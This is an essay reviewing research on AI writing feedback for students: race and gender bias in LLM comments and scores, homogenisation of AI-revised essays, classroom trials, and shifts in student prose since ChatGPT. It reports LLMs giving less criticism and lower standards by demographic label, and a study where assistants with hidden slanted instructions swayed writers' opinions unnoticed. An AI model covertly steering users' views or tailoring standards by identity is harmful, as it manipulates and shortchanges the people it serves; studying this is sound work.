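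The lists for race and gender also depended on the topic. Only 24 to 38 percent of their top words were the same in both writing tasks, compared with 63 to 72 percent for the lists about learning needs and motivation. Many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, but "leadership" fits an essay about community service better than one about a rock on Mars.

Tan and colleagues conclude that comments for Black, Hispanic and Asian students and English learners assumed a limited command of English, but the paper's word lists don't fully support this. The conclusion fits the words listed for Hispanic students, such as "English", "vocabulary" and "verb". But "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were less common in comments for students labelled Black than for those labelled white. The Black students seem to have received less criticism of every kind and more praise.

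### Names alone, and newer models

Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt, but many might leave a name on the essay. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily in place of the labels. Names associated with Black students raised the share of words from the "Black" list, and names that were not white or not male slightly raised the shares from the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" lists. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the labels.

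All four models are now old. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race, Gender* (Sparks, 2026), an *Education Week* article, noted that the study did not include the newest models, although the ones it tested commonly power educational tools.

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) tested some newer language models for gender bias in feedback on 600 student essays. Their prompts described the writer as John from a boys' school, Emily from a girls' school or Alex from a mixed school. They converted each set of comments into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distances between lists. The difference between John's and Emily's feedback was very large for Llama 3 8B (1.2 standard deviations), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.6) and small for GPT-5 mini (0.2). Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed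 no difference.

This suggests that the reaction to a stated gender depends on the model and may be weaker in some newer ones. But the distance doesn't measure how good the advice is. A comment that greets Emily by name differs from one that greets John, even if both recommend the same revision. Du and colleagues also looked at the wording and concluded that male students got more support for making their own choices. GPT-4o mini's feedback used such language at a rate of 28.0 per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, the neutral student. This is weak evidence of a bias against girls, because the rates for John and Emily were closer to each other than either was to Alex's.

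In a second experiment, Du and colleagues swapped gendered words inside the essays, changing "he" to "she", for example. Changing male words to female ones shifted the comments of all six models, but the reverse change had no clear effect. The swapped words mostly referred to people in the essays, not to the writers. Comments about a cowgirl will differ from comments about a cowboy, but that would not explain why only the male-to-female change had a clear effect.

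Race and language background may matter more than gender, but the evidence from newer models comes from tutoring. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs tutor a simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Telling the models that the student was an immigrant or not a native English speaker changed the tutoring more than gender or family income did. GPT-5-mini reacted more to explicit labels than to names, while Llama 3.1 8B reacted more to names. The study measured the size of these changes but not their direction, so it doesn't show which students got better help. It also doesn't show how the same models would comment on an essay. The newest models in both studies date from 2025.

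### Scores that rise with a description

If LLMs soften their comments for some students, they might also raise those students' scores. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (2026), a conference paper, reports what looks like such an effect. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents on a 100-point scale, with and without demographic details and with and without a rubric. On average, adding demographic details raised scores by 2.2 points and adding the rubric lowered them by 3.0. Scores given with both the details and the rubric did not differ significantly from scores given with neither.

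The paper interprets the rise as inflation in favour of marginalised students, but its group results only partly support this. Scores rose by 2.2 points for transgender and gender-diverse students and by 1.8 for Hispanic students, but they also rose by 1.7 for white students and did not change significantly for Black or Asian students. Since 79 percent of the sample was LGBQ+, the white students' gain may partly reflect sexual orientation. Or the models may grade more leniently whenever a prompt describes a person, as ChatGPT 3.5 seemed to do in the test by Warr and her colleagues.

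The texts were answers from a mental-health trial, not school essays. The three questions were about personal growth and social and emotional experiences. Human raters scored only 5 percent of the answers, to check the rubric, so the experiment can't show whether the higher or the lower scores were more accurate.

Scores can also depend on which students were scored earlier in the same conversation. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, the order of the prompts affected ChatGPT's scores in Warr's test, apparently because the model compared each student with the previous ones. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one chat would run into the same problem.

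### Teachers who praise more and criticise less

Human teachers have similar habits. Tan and colleagues cite Harber and colleagues (2012) on teachers, especially white teachers, who praise minority students too much. They also cite Croft and Schmader (2012), who found that evaluators worried about appearing racist withheld criticism from minority students. Students treated this way may feel encouraged but not learn what is wrong with their essays.

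Asking teachers to set higher expectations does not necessarily remove the differences. *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations...* (Evaristo, 2026) describes a national study of nearly 1,000 American elementary and middle-school teachers. Prompting them to give "wise feedback", which is built on high expectations, made their comments more specific but also brought out small differences by race and gender in what they wrote about students' ability and effort in mathematics.

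Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". This is plausible because the models are trained on human writing, but her experiment did not test it. Developers' efforts to make models polite about race could produce the same warm, uncritical comments. The pattern is also not entirely consistent. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Warr and others in which ChatGPT took a more authoritative tone with students whose background implied that they belonged to a racial minority.

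### Whether adapting comments is good teaching

Good teachers adapt their comments to the student, and many educators argue that acknowledging students' identities and experiences makes them more engaged at school. Tan and colleagues accept much of this, and write that a varied approach may be better than ignoring who students are. In *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (2026), Tan distinguishes teachers, who decide case by case from knowledge of one child, from LLMs, which apply the same pattern to every student with the same label.

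The strength of this defence depends on what information the label adds to the essay. An essay already shows whether its writer makes mistakes with verbs, so labelling her an English learner reveals no further errors to correct. In *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* (2024), ChatGPT 3.5 commented on history essays by 200 students without being told which of them were English learners. The quality of its comments did not differ between English learners and other students. The study judged quality on criteria such as accuracy and clear directions, so the comments could still have differed in focus. But the result suggests that much of what Tan and colleagues found came from the label rather than the writing.

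A label can still help a model decide how to explain something, since a student with a learning disability may well benefit from a shorter, simpler comment. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, though, the models also asked for simpler essays. GPT-4o advised one such student to split a sentence for the sake of "readers who may struggle with longer sentences". That advice lowers the standard for the student's writing, whereas a simpler comment would only have made the standard easier to meet. Race is a much poorer guide than a learning need, because it doesn't indicate which explanation a student would understand.

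The most serious objection to adapted comments is that some students miss out on advice about their arguments. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report she was worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. The word lists support this worry but don't settle it. "Evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" took up a smaller share of the comments for English learners, but that would also happen if a model kept all its advice on the argument and added remarks about grammar. Someone would have to count the comments of each kind per essay to tell the difference. Tan and colleagues also had no students revise anything, so their study doesn't show whether students write worse after getting such comments.

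The shifts by race in comments on an argument's quality fail the value-neutrality test in any case, because no rubric for argument makes race a criterion. Comments on an English learner's grammar could pass the test if the teacher had set grammar as a goal for that student.

Tan recommends that teachers review AI comments before passing them on, which takes up some of the time the tools are supposed to save. Leaving identity out of the prompt is easier, but the feedback then returns to its default focus on correction. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told *Education Week* that she gives the program her rubric and a specific goal instead. For example, she might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences for a short answer and should now aim for four or five.

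## What happens to an essay when a student revises with AI

Tan and colleagues examined comments, not revisions. Many other experiments compare essays produced with and without AI, but most of them can't show how students respond to feedback because the AI contributed text to the essays.

An LLM can write text for a student, edit her text, or comment on it and leave the changes to her. Only comments are feedback, and a comment has no effect until the student understands it, agrees with it and finds her own words. Experiments on writing and editing still give a reasonable clue to what a model's comments may favour, because they can show the direction in which it shifts an essay when it controls the wording.

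### Heavy users and neutral essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Some had it write most of the essay, while others asked it only for arguments or criticism.

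The researchers then divided the 55 people by how much they had used the model. The lighter-use group was the 28 who reported that the model had generated less than 40 percent of their text, and whose chat logs were consistent with that. The other 27 were heavy users. GPT-4o labelled each essay as for, against or neutral on the question.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase. A rise from 30 to about 51 percent of essays, for example, would be an increase of this size. The paper's introduction describes this as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance", which readers could easily take to mean that 70 percent of the essays changed position. The difference was statistically significant, although the paper gives the p-value as 0.017 in one place and below 0.036 in another.

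The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write their essay. The questionnaire before the task covered AI and writing habits but not money, so nobody knows what the heavy users thought about money beforehand. The paper's conclusion that their essays failed to convey their actual opinions goes further than this evidence allows. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 controls would avoid this problem. If the lighter users wrote neutral essays as often as the controls did, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 34 percent, which is hard to detect with 100 people.

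The result also depends on how GPT-4o distinguished qualified answers from neutral ones. One person in the control group argued that money brings happiness when it pays for food, safety or medical care, but not when it is spent on looking rich, an answer that could be classified as either.

Still, a drift towards neutrality is plausible, since LLMs often decline to take a side when asked contested questions directly. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the controls rated theirs, but were just as satisfied with the result.

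### Asking only for grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether writers can avoid all this by finishing an essay themselves and asking the AI only to tidy it. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked them to edit the drafts, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to revising it for grammar.

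To measure changes in meaning, they used an embedding model to convert each essay into a list of numbers, much as Du and colleagues did with feedback. They reduced each list to a point on a flat map and looked at how far, and in which direction, each revision moved the essay. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The LLMs' revisions generally moved essays further, and mostly in the same direction.

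One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar edit, Claude 3.5 Haiku deleted "perhaps" and changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion, which no longer follows.

But the paper's appendix suggests that a plain request for grammar edits carries much less risk of such changes than the summary implies. Without the expert's comments, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051 on the map. What the paper calls "minimal" edits moved them by 0.347 and 0.240. With a different embedding model, adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the measured effect of a grammar edit, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Those comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording,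 so a model that received them with a request for grammar edits had mixed instructions. The paper's headline finding comes from this condition.

The "minimal" edits were not minimal either. The models followed the prompt in the appendix, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", and used 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 percent more adjectives than the students had. These figures are good evidence of how LLMs rewrite essays, but not of how they make light edits.

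An essay's embedding also depends on its style. Replacing "I think" with an impersonal sentence changes the embedding even if the argument stays the same, so the distances measure changes in tone as well as meaning. The paper's evidence for changed conclusions consists of examples. In a stronger test, readers would state each version's position without knowing who had revised it, and researchers would count how often the position changed.

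Abdulhai and colleagues conclude from their examples that LLM edits pushed essays towards supporting self-driving cars. Heavy LLM users' essays about money, however, took sides less often. If the conclusion about cars is right, the direction of the change seems to depend on the topic, and a test on one topic is weak evidence about another.

### 1,375 essays rewritten three ways

Homogenisation, a fall in variety across a group of essays, is a separate worry from changes to any one essay. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) started with 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the Electoral College. GPT-5 mini edited or rewrote each essay three times, using a different prompt each time, and no students took part in the revision. It also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, which brought the total to 6,875 essays in five conditions, including the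 originals.

One prompt was little more than "Please improve the following essay". Another was an instruction to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and improve the links between paragraphs while keeping the student's perspective. The last was an instruction to rewrite the essay in the model's own way. GPT-5 then scored every essay three times for overall quality, from 1 to 6, and for five features of structure, from 1 to 5.

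For each feature the researchers calculated

homogenisation index = 1 − (variance after rewriting ÷ variance in the students' essays)

An index of 0 means the scores are as spread out as before, and a negative index means they are more spread out. For cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, the standard deviation fell from 0.47 to 0.22 under the simple prompt. Squaring these gives variances of about 0.22 and 0.05, so the index is 0.78.

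| | "Please improve" | Structural instructions | "In your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (students' essays: 2.69) | 4.55 | 4.23 | 4.74 |
| Index for cohesion | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Index for originality of structure | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Index for depth of argument | 0.47 | −0.89 | 0.52 |
| Index for number of perspectives | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.46 |
| Index for movement between abstract and concrete | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.31 |

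Quality scores rose by 1.5 to 2 points, though a GPT model was scoring a related model's prose and may have favored it. The spread of scores shrank most for cohesion, but this is also the least worrying loss of spread because the weak essays caught up, as a teacher would hope. Under the simple prompt, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12.

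The change in originality is a better reason for concern. After the rewrite, the 34 essays with the most original structures fell from an average of 2.86 to 2.05 on a scale of 1 to 5, while the 505 least original ones rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Some movement towards the middle is normal for any group chosen for its extreme scores, but a fall of 0.8 points is large on this scale. The average across all the essays rose slightly, from 1.51 to 1.74.

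Inoshita and colleagues' most striking claim is that a specific prompt can turn homogenisation into diversification. Their evidence is an index of −0.89 for depth of argument, and the pattern appeared on both topics. The standard deviation rose from 0.27 to 0.37 points, probably because nearly all the students scored close to 2 for depth, which left little spread to begin with. Even the essays GPT-5 mini wrote from scratch had a higher standard deviation (0.35) than those of the 1,375 students. The structural prompt also differed from the others in what it asked for as well as in how specific it was. The result does show that the wording of a request matters, but one such prompt can't establish that specific prompts protect variety in general.

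The deeper difficulty is that the spread of scores doesn't measure how varied the essays are. Two essays can both earn a 4 for cohesion and have nothing else in common, and essays that make the same three points can get different scores. Measuring variety requires comparing the essays with one another. Padmakumar and He (2023), cited by Inoshita and colleagues, did this in an experiment in which, again, the AI supplied text. People who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback, produced essays more alike in wording and content than people who wrote alone.

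### American suggestions for Indian writers

If a model's suggestions favour one style of prose, they may also erase differences between groups of writers. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) was an early test of this. In the study, 60 Indian and 58 American adults each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking a boss for leave. As they typed, 65 of the 118 participants received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. In this group, the AI wrote on average 53 percent of the text for the Indian participants and 42 percent for the Americans.

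The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum. A program trained to tell the two nationalities apart was right for 90.6 percent of the texts written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. For the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 percent of the time, so the suggestions removed most of what distinguished the two groups' emails. Corrected grammar does not explain the convergence, because errors fell by about the same amount in both groups.

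Some cultural detail was missing from the texts written with AI. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family, while one who accepted suggestions wrote of gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Writing about biryani with AI mentioned its "rich flavors". The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI, but it appeared in three of the texts written with AI. Christmas was always the first festival suggested, but the share who wrote about it hardly changed (3 of 24 without AI and 5 of 36 with it).

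The evidence that the two groups' writing became more alike is stronger than the evidence that Indian writing moved towards American writing. Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with AI by one group with texts written without it by the other. The Indian texts moved towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the American texts moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the Indian participants accepted more of the model's words, which could account for some of the difference. The significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each text appears in many pairs.

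A comment such as "Tell me more about how your family celebrates" could easily have the opposite effect and bring back the details that autocomplete left out. But asking the student to explain Diwali for readers who have never heard of it would push her towards the outsider's view. An autocomplete experiment can't show which effect AI feedback tends to have.

### Assistants that argue for one side

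Suggestions can also affect what writers believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 American adults wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others received suggested text from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Those who received suggestions still wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

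People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The critical assistant shifted answers almost as much the other way. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

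Convenience explains part of the effect on the posts, because people who finished in under 160 seconds were affected most. Those who took four to six minutes were still affected about half as much. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do, so the size of the effect doesn't show how much an ordinary chatbot would influence writers. They measured opinions only once, soon after the writing, so it's unclear whether the change lasted. Because the control group saw no arguments, the experiment can't separate the effect of writing with the assistant from that of reading its arguments.

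A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, published in March 2026, addressed that last question. Its topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Biased autocomplete again shifted people's attitudes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that it did so more strongly than reading ready-written arguments, and that it affected people of all political leanings. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

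The researchers explain this by saying that people hold a view more strongly after writing it down. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related process, though it does not claim strict proof of cause. A suggestion arrives while the writer is still deciding what to say, and it sets the framing. It becomes hers once she has put it in her own tone and tied it to her own experience.

The two explanations have different implications for feedback. Comments usually arrive after the student has chosen her framing, and reading them is more like reading ready-written arguments, so they might change opinions less. But if a comment tells her to argue that community service builds character, and she does, she writes the argument herself. If writing a view is what changes minds, that comment could influence her more than a sentence she accepted with one keystroke.

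### When the AI mostly comments

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 24 students, in three groups of eight, wrote about whether students should choose courses for interest or for jobs. One group had no AI, and another had unlimited access to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could write text for them. To try to keep the AI closer to the role of adviser, the experiment limited the third group to three prompts and answers of up to 100 words, and instructed the model to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas.

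Two writing consultants gave the students with limited access to the model and those with unlimited access almost the same average grade, between 88 and 90 percent. The limited group's essays were less similar to the model's answers (0.44 against 0.55), but the difference was not statistically significant. Christenson and colleagues suggest that limiting access may protect students' sense of authorship. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, a gap at least that large would appear about 31 percent of the time by chance.

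The design can't isolate the effect of comments either, because the limited group's model was told to guide rather than write, and the group also had fewer prompts and shorter answers. At least one student in that group still worked the model's responses into the essay. The experiment suggests that a tool can be restricted without lowering grades, but it could have detected only a very large drop in grades.

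The lighter AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment wrote essays that fell among the control group's on the map of meaning, and they felt about as strongly as the control group that their essays were creative and in their own voice. This fits the idea that asking AI for advice changes an essay less than asking it for text. But these 28 people had chosen to use the AI lightly, and some had refused to let it generate any of the essay, so they may have been more independent writers from the start.

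One of their chat logs also shows how easily feedback can end up as text in the essay. The writer pasted in a draft and asked how to make its thinking clearer. The draft mentioned "laughing at a great joke with family" as a happiness that costs nothing. The model recommended defining true happiness more explicitly and supplied a sample sentence. In the final essay, the writer cut the joke and copied the model's list: "spending time with loved ones, witnessing breathtaking moments, or simply enjoying nature". A feedback tool that offers sample sentences can therefore make students' wording more alike, much as autocomplete does. Students have to find their own words when a tool only asks questions or points to a weak paragraph.

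The university students in the 2021 collection all revised after an expert's comments, and their essays still moved in many directions. When LLMs revised using the same comments, the essays moved mostly in one direction. This suggests that much of the convergence comes from letting a model do the rewriting. AI comments may also contribute, since LLMs tend to comment on the same passages as one another, but this comparison doesn't test that because a human expert wrote the comments.

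Randomised trials of AI feedback could supply the missing evidence. Inoshita and colleagues cite two, both as studies of quality rather than variety. In Meyer and colleagues (2024), comments from GPT-3.5 improved revisions by 459 German secondary students. In Zhang (2025), AI feedback improved the organisation and content of 259 university students' writing. If the drafts survive, a researcher could compare the essays within each group before and after revision to see whether those by students who received AI comments grew more alike in wording, structure or opinion than the rest.

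## Whether students keep what the machine rewards

Most of the experiments on revision examined only the essay that had received the comments, so they do not show whether the changes persist in essays a student later writes without the tool.

A convincing test would randomly assign students to one of two feedback tools, only one of which favours some feature of style. Months later everyone would write another essay without any tool. Researchers would count the feature in that essay and have people score its quality separately. Suppose, to invent an example, that one tool discourages the first person and the other ignores it. Both groups start at 30 first-person pronouns per 1,000 words. In essays revised with the tools the rates are 18 and 28, and three months later they are 26 and 29. Then

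share kept = later difference ÷ difference during use = (29 − 26) ÷ (28 − 18) = 0.3

and about 30 percent of the tool's effect has lasted. Quality scores alone could miss this, since the two groups might write equally good essays in different styles.

Lasting effects are also hard to detect because they are usually smaller than immediate ones. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 16/d² students in each group. Detecting half a standard deviation takes 64 students per group. If only a third of that difference lasts, the trial needs 576 per group, which is more than any of the classroom trials below had in total. Adjusting for a writing sample from before the trial would lower the number, but not to the size of a single class.

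### Classroom trials of AI feedback

*Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 90 students in an education course at the University of Zurich. Each student was randomly assigned to receive comments from a teacher, another student or a custom version of GPT-4, and wasn't told which. All three sources used the same nine criteria. Every student had already commented on a classmate's work, so practice in giving feedback could not explain the results.

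Adjusted for first-draft quality, argumentation scores for the revisions averaged 3.04 out of 4 in the teacher group and 2.59 in the LLM group. Scores for formal quality, which included referencing and spelling, averaged 4.64 out of 6 with teachers' comments, 4.65 with other students' and 4.17 with the LLM's. The groups did not differ significantly on content. First drafts had averaged 2.56 for argumentation and 4.16 for formal quality. By these figures, the LLM's comments barely improved either and left little change that could persist, although Weidlich and colleagues write that all three groups improved.

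One of the nine criteria gave top marks for fully neutral language with no colloquialisms, which is a preference about style. The coders combined this criterion with the soundness of the argument into one score, so the results can't show whether anyone's prose became more neutral. The course also had a second graded assignment, which could have been checked for colloquial language as a small test of whether any change lasted, but Weidlich and colleagues looked only at revisions and left transfer to later research.

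*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that came closer to testing what students keep. It studied 354 students in an introductory economics course at an American public university. Teaching assistants commented on essays either unaided or with suggestions from an LLM, which they could adopt, edit or dismiss. Students whose assistants had the suggestions wrote revisions that were better by half a standard deviation. The groups showed no statistically significant difference on a test, taken after the revision, of what they had learned. The rubrics dealt with gaps in economic knowledge and deliberately left out prose, so the trial did not measure style, dialect or opinion.

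Its design could still be used to answer the question about style. The two groups swapped conditions for the second assignment. When students wrote their first drafts of it, the groups differed systematically only in the kind of feedback they had received on the first assignment. Any difference in style between those drafts would therefore be a lasting effect of the earlier comments. With about 177 students in each group, the comparison could detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. However, it would test AI suggestions that a person had checked, and unchecked comments might have a larger effect.

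A programming trial suggests that scores alone can miss effects that last after automated feedback ends. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes how Pankiewicz and Baker gave some students GPT feedback on their code and tested all the students before and after, two months apart. On the final test, which everyone took without the feedback, the students who had been using it finished faster (27 minutes against 33) and fixed errors more quickly, but they scored no higher. The same paper notes that the German pupils in Meyer and colleagues' trial later wrote a second essay on a new topic. If they wrote it without comments, researchers could still count features of style in it.

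The evidence on younger students is mostly about what they think of the tools. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics*, Zheldibayeva, de Oliveira Nascimento and colleagues (2026) followed 143 students in grades 7 to 11 at five American schools who used CyberScholar, a program that comments on drafts according to the teacher's own rubric and materials. In 79 survey responses and 18 interviews in focus groups, students reported using it to refine organisation, elaboration and style, and noticing improvements as they revised. Some complained that its ratings were inconsistent. The researchers state that they did not set out to measure learning or causal effects. If the students did keep a preference from CyberScholar, it might well be their teacher's, since the program worked from the teacher's rubric.

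Zheldibayeva and colleagues also cite an experiment with 60 Turkish high-school students, in which those who got feedback from Grammarly improved more over several essays than those who got it only from a teacher. The result is encouraging for quality, but unless the students wrote the last essay without Grammarly, the gain may come partly from the program catching their errors.

| Trial or study | Later work without the tool | Measure of style, dialect or opinion |
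|---|---|---|
| Weidlich and colleagues, 90 students | None | Academic style, but merged with argumentation |
| Lu and colleagues, 354 students | Test of economics | None |
| Pankiewicz and Baker, programming | Test of programming | None |
| Zheldibayeva and colleagues, 143 students | None | Students' own remarks about style |

None of them measured whether students' use of dialect or their opinions had changed. A broader review by Fesler and colleagues (2026), summarised by Zheldibayeva and colleagues, found only 20 high-quality causal studies of AI in schools among more than 800. In those 20, AI tools often raised performance, but the gains often shrank when students were tested without AI. Stylistic preferences might fade too, but a student can remember a rule such as never writing "I" even after forgetting how to build a counterargument.

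### Washback from tests and scorers

Students may also pick up a scorer's preferences from teachers who teach to the test, an effect called washback. ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills*, an opinion piece from an American association of educators, argued before the SAT changed in 2005 that how standardised tests are designed and scored indirectly dictates what schools teach. This is plausible, but it applies equally to tests that people score, so evidence that teachers teach to a writing test is not by itself evidence about automated scoring.

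To isolate the scorer, researchers would need a test that keeps its questions and rubric but moves from human to machine scoring in some districts before others. They could then calculate

effect of the scorer = change in essays where scoring switched − change where it did not

using ordinary classroom essays, because a student may write for the machine on test day only. When a whole state switches at once, as Texas did, no districts are left for the comparison.

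In practice the direct evidence is thin.

Gong (2023), in *Challenges and opportunities for spoken English learning and instruction*, used questionnaires and interviews to study how the program that scores TOEFL speaking affects Chinese learners, and called washback from such scoring underexplored. Speaking also differs from essay writing. Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Automated Essay Scoring System Reduce Motivation to Learn English Writing?*, describe Pigai, the most widely used essay scorer in China, which returns a score, error feedback and suggestions within seconds. Students could therefore find out by trial and error which changes raise their scores. Gui and colleagues write that Pigai has helped students improve their English writing and that some students resist it, but neither shows whether students' style has moved towards what Pigai rewards.

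Teaching can also influence scoring programs. E-rater's five-paragraph plan was a teaching strategy first, so even if most students at a school write five-paragraph essays, that doesn't prove they learned to do so from a scoring program. Some GRE candidates in mainland China may have memorised paragraphs, but that doesn't prove a program's influence either, because they could have had human raters in mind.

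### Student writing before and after ChatGPT

In *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, Mak and Walasek (2025) analysed 4,820 research reports written by 2,000 psychology students at the University of Warwick between 2016 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the reports became more formal than earlier trends predicted. Their tone also became more positive, regardless of topic or whether the results were statistically significant. Use of words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve", rose sharply until 2024 and fell in 2025.

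Grades and examiners' feedback did not change, so the human markers apparently gave no extra credit for the new style. Mak and Walasek also had GPT models rewrite reports from before 2022, and the rewrites resembled recent reports more closely in style and tone than the originals did. Mak has since extended the data to 2026 and added a measure of how similar the reports' content is, according to a talk announcement from the University of Hong Kong (2026). That measure is more directly relevant to homogenisation than a count of formal words.

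*How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 56,878 short essays from a free online course on the ethics of AI, whose questions had stayed the same since 2020. The essays averaged 150.5 words and punctuation marks before ChatGPT's release and 230.1 a year or more after it, with a sharp jump around March 2023. "Delve" became ten times as common but still appeared only about once in 150 essays, while "crucial" went from about one use in 55 essays to one in five. The broad topics that students discussed did not noticeably change.

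The ratio of different words to total words, a measure of how varied the vocabulary is, also fell from 0.617 to 0.577. This may be only because the essays had grown by half, since the ratio falls as any text gets longer and common words recur.

The most detailed comparison comes from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) examined 1,619 reports from one introductory statistics course. They measured 66 features of grammar and style and trained a program to find the weighted sums of these features that best separated three kinds of text: student reports from 2021 and 2022, academic prose by four LLMs, and articles by professional statisticians. The program correctly classified more than 99 percent of new texts.

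Reports from 2024 and 2025 moved away from the earlier student style, towards a mixture of professional and LLM prose. Clauses built on "-ing" forms rose by 0.93 standard deviations and average word length by 0.89, both in the direction of LLM prose, while first-person pronouns fell by 0.28. "Enhance" appeared 14 times in the earlier reports and 122 times in the later ones, and "underscore" rose from 0 uses to 35. Several features typical of the professionals became rarer, so Colando and colleagues suspect that students sounded more expert only because they picked up features of LLM prose.

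They also split each report into fifths and used a version of the program to estimate the probability that each fifth was in the earlier student style.

| Part of the report | 2021–2022 | 2024–2025 | Fall in points | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 32.6% | 26.9% | 5.7 | 17.5 |
| Data | 91.5% | 85.6% | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Methods | 97.2% | 93.5% | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Results | 94.3% | 87.5% | 6.8 | 7.2 |
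| Discussion | 75.2% | 61.0% | 14.2 | 18.8 |

Colando and colleagues conclude that introductions and discussions changed most, and suggest that students consult LLMs for the parts they find hardest to write or least important. In percentage points, only the discussion stands out. The introduction's relative fall is large because it started from a low point, as introductions had never sounded much like the rest of a student's report.

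### Learned habits and pasted text

All three comparisons show that the work students hand in has changed. They can't show how much of the change students would reproduce on their own. For any feature of style,

observed change = p × D + (1 − p) × h

where p is the share of text that an LLM wrote, D is the gap between LLM prose and the old student prose, and h is the change in what students write themselves. Suppose LLM prose has 20 more abstract nouns per 1,000 words than students used to write, and the average has risen by 4. LLMs may have written a fifth of the text while students' own habits stayed the same. Or students may have written every word and picked up 4 more abstract nouns per 1,000 words. A tenth of LLM text and a learned change of 2.2 would fit equally well.

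Asking students does not settle the value of p. The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* mentions a sector-wide survey in which up to 88 percent of students said they used ChatGPT for assessments, yet no students at Warwick disclosed using AI, despite clear guidelines. Having GPT rewrite old reports doesn't help either, because a student who had learned to write like ChatGPT would produce the same shift as one who pasted its text.

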